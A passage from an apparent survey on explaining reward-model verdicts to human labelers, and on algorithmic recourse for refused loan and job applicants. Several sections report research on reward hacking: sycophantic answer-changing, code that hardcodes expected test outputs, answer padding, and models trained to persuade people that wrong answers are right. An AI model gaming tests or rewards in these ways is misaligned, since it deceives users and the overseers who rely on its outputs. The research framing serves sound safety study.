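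Suppose a labeler sees that an answer won because it "lists side effects" and "recommends seeing a doctor". Both reasons could be true and could have determined the score, even if the answer also contains a false claim that no criterion covers. Even a perfectly faithful explanation wouldn't reveal that claim, so the labeler would need to look for what the rubric had left out.

Reward models without rubrics have similar gaps. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs of answers, one sound and one with a deliberate flaw. The models preferred the sound answer in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs. When caveats had been removed from professional advice, one model preferred the sound answer in only 21.4% of pairs. The professional answers and their flawed versions were about equally long, so a "length" reason code would not have helped checkers notice these errors.

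### Making the score harder to game

A rubric that stays the same throughout training gives the policy model a fixed target. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) left out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick would always work. On science questions, a stronger judge's rating of a model trained with the full rubric fell 21.5 points from its peak by the end of training. With half the criteria left out at each step, the rating still fell 16.4 points. Random omission also can't add a criterion that the rubric never had. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs the rubric's defects before training begins.

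Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained one model to attack a reward model and another to catch it. The "Hacker" wrote responses that scored highly and avoided detection. The "Auditor" read the reward model's internal activity and learned to tell exploits from good responses. The researchers then trained a new policy model and multiplied each reward by a factor that shrank toward zero when the Auditor suspected an exploit. (This lowers the reward only when the score is positive, because shrinking a negative score raises it.)

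These results are for policy models based on Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer because the user disagrees. Code gaming means passing tests without solving the problem, for example by hardcoding the expected outputs.

| | Before reward training | Ordinary reward training | With the Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 36.4% |
| Code gaming | 3.8% | 56.9% | 18.4% |
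| Average length in tokens | 142 | 341 | 157 |

Helpfulness barely changed, at 78.6 with the Auditor and 79.2 without it. Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's responses also helped, but less. It left sycophancy at 43.1% and code gaming at 32.3%.

The Auditor gives a probability that a response is genuine, but no reason. The probability is enough to adjust a reward, and labelers could also use it to decide which verdicts to check first. They would still have to work out what was wrong, and a warning from an AI could make them too quick to reject a good response.

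### Could labelers' explanations help the policy model?

The policy model isn't given the reasons shown to labelers, but it can learn to game the reward model from scores alone. In Wang, Hao and colleagues' study, the policy model found most of the planted preferences from the scores it received. A borrower may apply for a few loans a year, while the policy model in Yang and colleagues' experiments received scores for 16 attempts at the same prompt in a single training step.

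Reasons could still influence a policy model indirectly, most likely through the labels. If the reason "thoroughness" persuades labelers to approve padded answers, a policy model trained against the next reward model will earn more reward for padding without ever reading the explanation.

The explanations could also reach the policy model as text. A developer might save them and later use them as writing advice, or include them in training data along with labelers' comments. The policy model would then have a written description of what scores well. Published labeling guides could end up in a later model's training data in the same way.

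These routes follow from how training works, but the size of their effects is unknown. A developer could measure the effect on labels by collecting two sets of labels, one with explanations and one without, and training a reward model and a policy model on each. Keeping explanations out of the policy model's training data would close the text route but not the route through labels.

### Explanations that win approval

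Choosing between two explanation systems by how often labelers agree with them is risky, because higher agreement can come with more missed mistakes. In the invented example of 100 verdicts, the labeler accepted 76 without explanations and 88 with them, but missed twice as many mistakes when given explanations.

Training can apply the same pressure automatically. If a generative reward model earns a reward whenever a labeler approves its verdict and critique, it can earn more by judging better or by arguing more persuasively. It will rely more on persuasion if persuasive arguments are easier to produce than good judgments. Arguing more persuasively without judging better is gaming in Miller and colleagues' sense, with the labeler as the scoring rule.

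Something similar has already happened with ordinary answers. Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that training on human feedback made language models better at convincing people that wrong answers were right, but no better at the tasks. They studied whole answers, so a two-word reason code might persuade people less, though it takes less effort to accept.

*Truthful or Fabricated?* (2025) treats misleading explanations as a form of reward hacking and proposes causal attribution as a remedy. This remedy makes sense for critiques. If a critique praises accuracy but the attribution shows that the score depended on headings, the mismatch is a reason to reject the critique.

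Planted mistakes and edit tests are safer ways to choose explanations, because they don't depend on labelers' approval. But an explainer trained to pass the edit tests could game those too, for example by naming qualities that make the rewriting model tidy up the rest of the text. The final check should therefore use a rewriting model that wasn't used in training.

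## Should an explanation tell people how to change the outcome?

An explanation can be accurate and hard to game without giving a refused applicant any way to change the outcome. Many researchers think lenders owe applicants this recourse as well. The argument is strong for loans and jobs, provided the recommended change also makes someone a better borrower or employee. It mostly doesn't apply to labelers, who want to dispute a reward model's verdict when they disagree with it. The facts that help them do so are often ones a lender would be right to leave out of its advice to applicants.

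### The case for recourse

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, define recourse as a person's ability to get the outcome they want from a fixed model by changing inputs they can act on, such as income but not age. They argue that without recourse, a rejected applicant has no control over the decision and will be refused for as long as the lender uses the model. Transparency doesn't solve this, because even a simple published formula can leave people with no way to change their outcome.

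"Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification" suggests giving each refused applicant a "flipset", a list of changes, any one of which would reverse the decision. In its invented example, the applicant could go from five credit cards to three, cut their debt from $3,250 to $1,000, or open both a savings account and a retirement account.

They also checked how easily a lender can remove recourse without noticing. Using records of 30,000 credit card customers, they trained a series of simple models, pushing some of them to use fewer features. The error rate barely changed, but the models with fewer features left some people with no way to get approved. The cause was a feature recording whether someone had ever defaulted, which nobody can undo. A lender could use recent defaults instead, so in this case providing recourse would probably reduce accuracy very little.

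Recourse can also be possible but too demanding. When Ustun and colleagues left people under 35 out of a different model's training data, the typical refused young adult had to move some feature by at least 66 percentile points to get approved, compared with 14 when the data included everyone. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) likewise distinguishes how much people can change from how much the advice requires of them.

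Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020) make the philosophical case for recourse, the ability to get a bad decision reversed, in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*. Someone may need a loan to buy a car, the car to reach a job, and the job to support a family, so a refusal can upset a whole plan. The paper calls recourse a "modally robust good", meaning that it benefits people in many situations that might arise, as well as in the current one. Friendship is another example, since a friend would still be on your side if things went badly. A person who can count on recourse has reason to make long-term plans.

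They offer a second argument for readers who put human dignity first. On Kant's view, dignity depends on the capacity to choose goals and direct one's own life, and people can't do that under rules they don't understand. Explaining what would have changed the result is one clear way to help them understand the rules. Both arguments are about the person affected by the decision.

### Reasons with no way out

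A list of top factors can be true and offer no recourse at all. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, propose scoring each factor by how often changing it would reverse the decision:

responsiveness of factor j = P(approval, given a random feasible change to factor j)

Feasible changes exclude impossible ones, such as getting younger. They include knock-on effects, such as growing older while building up a longer account history.

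In their small example, the model refuses a 24-year-old who has three loans and no guarantor.

| Factor | Feasible change | Decision | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of loans | Down to 2 | Approved | 2/3 |
| | Down to 1 | Refused | |
| | Down to 0 | Approved | |
| Guarantor | Add one | Approved | 1 |
| Age | None | – | 0 |

The model is strange because it approves this person with two loans or none but refuses them with one. An applicant who saw only "number of loans" might pay off two loans and be refused again. A score of 2/3 means that some changes won't work, but it doesn't identify them. It also doesn't account for effort, and finding a guarantor may be much harder than paying off a loan.

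Cheon and colleagues then tested the kind of list lenders commonly produce. They trained models on three public lending datasets and used SHAP and LIME to pick the top four factors for each person the models rejected. A factor counted as responsive if changing it alone could lead to approval. "Boosted trees" in the table are models that add up the outputs of many small decision trees.

| Data | Model | Applicants whom no single change would help | LIME lists with no responsive factor | SHAP lists with no responsive factor |
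|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity credit | Logistic | 59% | 93% | 77% |
| | Boosted trees | 75% | 93% | 82% |
| German loans | Logistic | 26% | 92% | 100% |
| | Boosted trees | 32% | 100% | 99% |
| Give Me Some Credit | Logistic | 28% | 66% | 47% |
| | Boosted trees | 24% | 42% | 43% |

So between 42% and 100% of the standard lists included no factor that would have helped on its own. As the first column of percentages shows, some of this was unavoidable, because those applicants either had to change several factors together or could not have been approved whatever they changed. In the other cases, one change would have been enough, but the tools left it off the list. With the logistic model on the German data, 74% of refused applicants could have got the loan by changing one factor, and SHAP never listed it.

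Dropping the factors that nobody can change still left 31–80% of the lists without any factor that the applicant could change to get a different outcome. A factor that people can change in principle may not help a particular applicant.

Even when changing a factor would change the outcome, naming that factor can mislead someone who doesn't know which way or how far to change it. In a version of the Give Me Some Credit data with finer-grained numbers, one applicant with a monthly income of 4,100 could get approved only by earning at least 581 less. Another, who was using 99% of their available credit, would have got the loan at 66% but not at 55%. The one-directional constraints that Nair and colleagues recommend would prevent most of these cases.

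Cheon and colleagues would list only responsive factors, meaning those a person could change to get a different decision. If there were none, they would withhold the explanation and alert the developer or a regulator. This protects people from useless advice, but people who can't change the decision arguably have the most need to know the reasons for it. The approach also conflicts with American notice law, which requires reasons even when the applicant can't act on them.

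*From Explanation to Recommendation* suggests settling this by treating recourse as a problem of recommendation instead of explanation. A lender could then send its reasons and its advice under separate headings, instead of using one statement for both purposes.

### Opposite advice for similar applicants

*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that, for some models, it is impossible to always give nearly identical applicants nearly identical advice on how to change the outcome, even though doing so seems fair.

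They consider an attribution that gives each feature a number, which the applicant reads as a direction to move in. The attribution is "recourse sensitive" if it points toward a change that would satisfy the applicant whenever one exists within their reach, a distance δ. It is "robust" if it varies continuously, so that a tiny change in the applicant's record never makes the advice jump. The theorem states that, for any δ above zero, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method has both properties. It requires these conditions:

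- The applicant cares only about the model's output before and after the change.
- There is some pair of outputs for which moving from the first to the second would satisfy the applicant, but staying at the first would not.
- Applicants may change any feature, or at most a fixed number of features, or may move only in certain directions.
- The possible records include a straight line longer than δ, and someone at any point on it is allowed to move to any other.

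An invented lender shows why the two properties conflict. It offers loans of up to 12 months or of at least 36 months, and refuses anything in between. Applicants can change the length they request by up to 18 months. Someone who asks for 14 months has to shorten the loan, because 36 is out of reach, and someone who asks for 34 months has to lengthen it, because 12 is out of reach. If the advice is a number that varies smoothly from negative ("shorten") to positive ("lengthen"), it must be zero for some request between 14 and 34 months. That applicant would be told to change nothing, and the lender would refuse the loan. The only alternative is for the advice to jump, so that people asking for 23.9 and 24.1 months, for example, are told to do opposite things.

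Fokkema and colleagues also prove that the conflict disappears if applicants can change anything and the set of approved records is convex, meaning that any record between two approved ones is also approved. Pointing applicants to the nearest approved record then gives advice that works and doesn't change abruptly when their records change slightly. Every simple weighted sum with a pass mark has a convex set of approved records, but adding a single squared term can bring the conflict back.

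They think a lender who has to choose should put advice that works ahead of advice that varies smoothly, and they are surely right. They also suggest offering several directions at once. An applicant who wants 24 months would see both "shorten to 12" and "lengthen to 36", and so would similar applicants. A flipset already does something like this, so the theorem is mainly an argument against giving people one piece of advice as if it were the only option.

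### When recourse causes more mistakes

Advice that works for each applicant can still make a lender's decisions less accurate. *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven, 2023) shows that this can happen even if everyone who follows the advice truly becomes more likely to repay.

This is because the easiest successful change takes an applicant just over the pass mark, where the model is least certain. In an invented example that follows the theorem, 100 refused applicants each have a 10% chance of repaying, and the lender approves anyone with at least a 50% chance.

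| | Before advice | After advice, if it makes people better able to repay | After advice, if it changes only their records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of repaying | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| Lender's decision | Refuse all | Approve all | Approve all |
| Wrong decisions | 10 | 50 | 90 |
| Loans repaid | 0 | 50 | 10 |

In tests of predicting income from American census data, the error rates of five neural networks rose from about 16% to between 25% and 38% after recourse. There were exceptions, including a fall from 15% to 5% for one model and one way of finding counterfactuals. Nobody had actually followed the advice, so Fokkema and colleagues used another model to estimate how people's true outcomes would change.

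They conclude that recourse isn't reliably beneficial, but accuracy is a narrow measure of benefit. In the middle column, 50 people repay loans they wouldn't otherwise have had, while another 50 default, which hurts them as well as the lender. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad a default is for each of them.

The result also assumes that applicants are refused only if their chance of default is above 50%. The Wells Fargo illustration sets that limit at 25%, so people who truly improved just enough to pass would default a quarter of the time, not half. For a cautious lender, recourse that leads to real improvement is therefore less risky than the theorem may suggest.

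A lender that expects people to follow its advice can also raise the pass mark to compensate. The same applicants then get loans as before, but some must first follow the advice to qualify. This reduces their risk of default if the advice makes them better able to repay, but it is a lot of wasted effort if the advice changes only their records.

### Advice that expires

A counterfactual implies that a person who makes the suggested changes will get a different outcome when they reapply. Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* that this holds only if the model stays the same until then. Lenders and employers update their models regularly, and König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) show in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* that the advice can itself change the model.

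Their example, like Miller and colleagues', is a company that hires programmers. Good candidates tend to have either a master's degree or a lot of activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so the company could advise rejected applicants to get the degree or increase their activity. The degree should remain a good sign, but if enough applicants use software that posts to GitHub automatically, activity will stop predicting skill. The next model will then give it no weight and reject the people who followed the advice to increase it.

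König and colleagues compared three ways of choosing advice. Ordinary counterfactuals and "causal recourse" both aim only at acceptance, though causal recourse also accounts for how changing one feature affects others. The third method aims to make the person qualified and recommends changes only to things that cause qualification. In a test based on college admissions, where the model predicted first-year grades, the acceptance rate among people who had followed either of the first two kinds of advice fell by nearly 80% after the model was updated. With the third method, it didn't fall in any of the settings they tested. Because they had deliberately made the non-causal changes easier, the 80% drop is evidence that the problem can be severe, but not that it is common.

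Advice about real causes can also stop working once the model is updated. In another example from the same paper, applicants with a degree have a 55% chance of being qualified, and the company accepts anyone whose chance is at least 50%. It rejects only people who have neither a degree nor GitHub activity. These people also tend to lack autonomy, which isn't one of the model's inputs. If they all get degrees, only about 18% of them become qualified. When this group makes up a fifth of the new training data, the updated model rejects everyone with a degree, including people who already had one before the advice was given.

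### Requiring real improvement

König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022) propose the third method in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* and argue that recourse should always aim at improvement. Suppose a hospital uses a model to keep out visitors who probably have Covid. Taking cough drops may hide a visitor's symptoms and get them in, but only something like a vaccination lowers their risk of infection.

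They think recommending the cough drops causes problems whether or not the organization guarantees to honor the advice. If it does, it has committed itself to decisions it knows are wrong. If it doesn't, people may make the effort and still get turned away. When people really improve, by contrast, an accurate model's output should reflect that even after an update.

They put a number on this. Let γ be the probability that the recommended action makes the person qualified, and t the score needed for acceptance. For a model whose average score after the action equals γ, the chance of acceptance is at least:

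(γ − t) / (1 − t)

With γ at 95% and t at 50%, that comes to 90%. In a simulated hiring test, the two older methods recommended only polishing a GitHub profile, and almost nobody who did so became qualified. The improvement-focused method recommended a degree or work experience.

The most serious objection is that the method requires causal knowledge, which König and colleagues admit is rarely available. A lender with the wrong causal model could confidently tell people to do years of useless work. Ustun and colleagues suggest a less demanding version, in which the lender lists every change that would reverse the decision and keeps those likely to improve repayment. The lender would still have to estimate how each change affects repayment.

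Real improvement also takes longer than gaming the model. An applicant who needs work now might reasonably spend an afternoon making their GitHub profile busier rather than years earning a degree. König and colleagues accept that gaming can be justified when a model does something morally questionable.

A lender that selects advice for the applicant's own good is deciding for them, which Barocas and colleagues call "paternalism in the name of autonomy". To choose well, the lender would have to learn a lot about the applicant's life and so intrude on their privacy. If it hides an easy way it knows to change the outcome, it also leaves the applicant with a false picture of the rules, which is hard to reconcile with the argument from dignity.

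The improvement requirement seems right for a lender's recommendations, but it's a poor test of what the lender should disclose, because an applicant may have other uses for the information.

### Whose recourse is at stake with a reward model?

When a lender refuses someone credit, that person reads the explanation and acts on it. With a reward model, one response loses to another, but the labeler reads the explanation, the policy model changes its behavior, and the developer controls the scoring. Recourse (a way to change the outcome) could therefore mean several things.

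A labeler who disputes a verdict thinks B is the better response and wants the record to reflect that. König and colleagues (2022) call this goal contestability and distinguish it from recourse. An explanation for contesting a decision has to show the model's actual grounds, whereas advice can be more selective and should reflect how the world works. They imagine someone who is turned away from an event because a model associates their country of origin with Covid. Getting vaccinated might be good advice, but to object, this person needs to know that the model would have predicted a lower risk if they came from a different country. They can't change where they come from, but knowing this gives them grounds to object.

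A labeler needs more than an explanation to change the outcome. If the developer throws out labels that disagree with the reward model, or lets two other labelers outvote every objection, even a perfect explanation won't help. The interface should let the labeler record the objection itself, such as "length shouldn't have counted here", and someone has to read it.

Some labelers may also have a personal stake. If a vendor rated its labelers by how often they agreed with the reward model, a labeler with a low rating could lose work, much like a refused applicant. The easiest advice for raising the rating would be to agree with the model more often, which would give the labeler recourse without improving their judgment. König and colleagues' requirement would apply in full here, since good advice would help the labeler judge responses better.

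A standard reward model can average away the preferences of a minority of labelers. Suppose 70% of labelers prefer short answers to some kind of question and 30% prefer long ones. The model learns a score gap of about 0.85 in favor of short answers, because the sigmoid turns that gap into a 70% probability that the short answer is preferred. A policy model trained to earn the highest score will then tend to give everyone short answers.

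The minority has lost something, but no single decision caused the loss and nobody notifies them of it. Recourse in the usual sense wouldn't help, since they would have to change their own taste. The idea of real improvement doesn't fit either, because neither preference is a mistake. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano quote the philosopher Condorcet on one of the worst parts of poverty, "the idea of being counted for nothing". The minority's complaint is a mild version of that. It would be more serious if the disagreement concerned religion or politics and millions of people relied on the same chatbot.

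A setting they can change, separate scores for different groups, or more labelers who share their views would help them. An explanation of one verdict wouldn't reveal the problem, so the developer would also have to report how the labelers split.

Ustun and colleagues define recourse against a fixed model, but a developer can retrain the model. The most useful counterfactual for a developer may therefore be one that changes the model rather than the responses. In the invented A/B example, B would win if the weight on length were below about 0.14 instead of 0.2, with the other weights unchanged. One pair is a weak reason to change a weight, but a few hundred disputes about length would be a good reason. An ordinary reward model has no such weight to adjust, so the developer would have to change the training data, as He and colleagues did to reduce superficial habits.

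### Padding or correctness

In the A/B example, B could win in two ways, which differ greatly in responsiveness. Suppose a feasible change moves one quality to any other value between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely.

| Quality | B's score now | B wins if the score is above | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| Correctness | 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Safety | 0.9 | Not possible | 0 |

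An explanation that followed König and colleagues would leave out length, because padding doesn't make a response better. The labeler would then read only that B would have won with a higher correctness score. This is true but badly misleading, because B was already the more correct response, and the labeler could easily conclude that the reward model had penalized B for its errors. The labeler needs to see that padding B would also have made it win, because that exposes the reward model's fault, even though nobody should recommend padding to the policy model.

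The same reversal applies to audits. Ustun and colleagues count how many refused applicants could get approved by changing something within their power, and they want that number to be high. A developer checking a reward model would want a low count of losing responses that could win just by adding padding.

The moral case for recourse rests on an applicant's plans, livelihood and dignity, so it doesn't apply to response B, which should lose if A is really better. The unfairness of giving similar applicants opposite advice mostly doesn't apply either. The theorem could still apply to a reward model's named scores, though not directly to text, which doesn't vary continuously. The invented model avoids the problem because it is a weighted sum. With a neural network, the advice for making B win could well be "add detail" for one draft and "cut detail" for a nearly identical one. That would wrong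 nobody, but a labeler who saw only one piece of advice would get a poor idea of what the model rewards.

Reward models also lose accuracy, but in a different way. A policy model that pads its answers is like an applicant who changes only their record. An applicant would stop at the pass mark, but training keeps pushing the score up even after a response has beaten its rival, so the worst mistakes may come where the reward model looks most confident.

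Advice on how to change an outcome can stop working when the model is replaced. An applicant who has spent a year following it then has reason to complain, but a developer wants padding to stop raising an answer's score as soon as possible. If labelers mark padded answers down, length will stop predicting what people prefer, and the next reward model will rely on it less.
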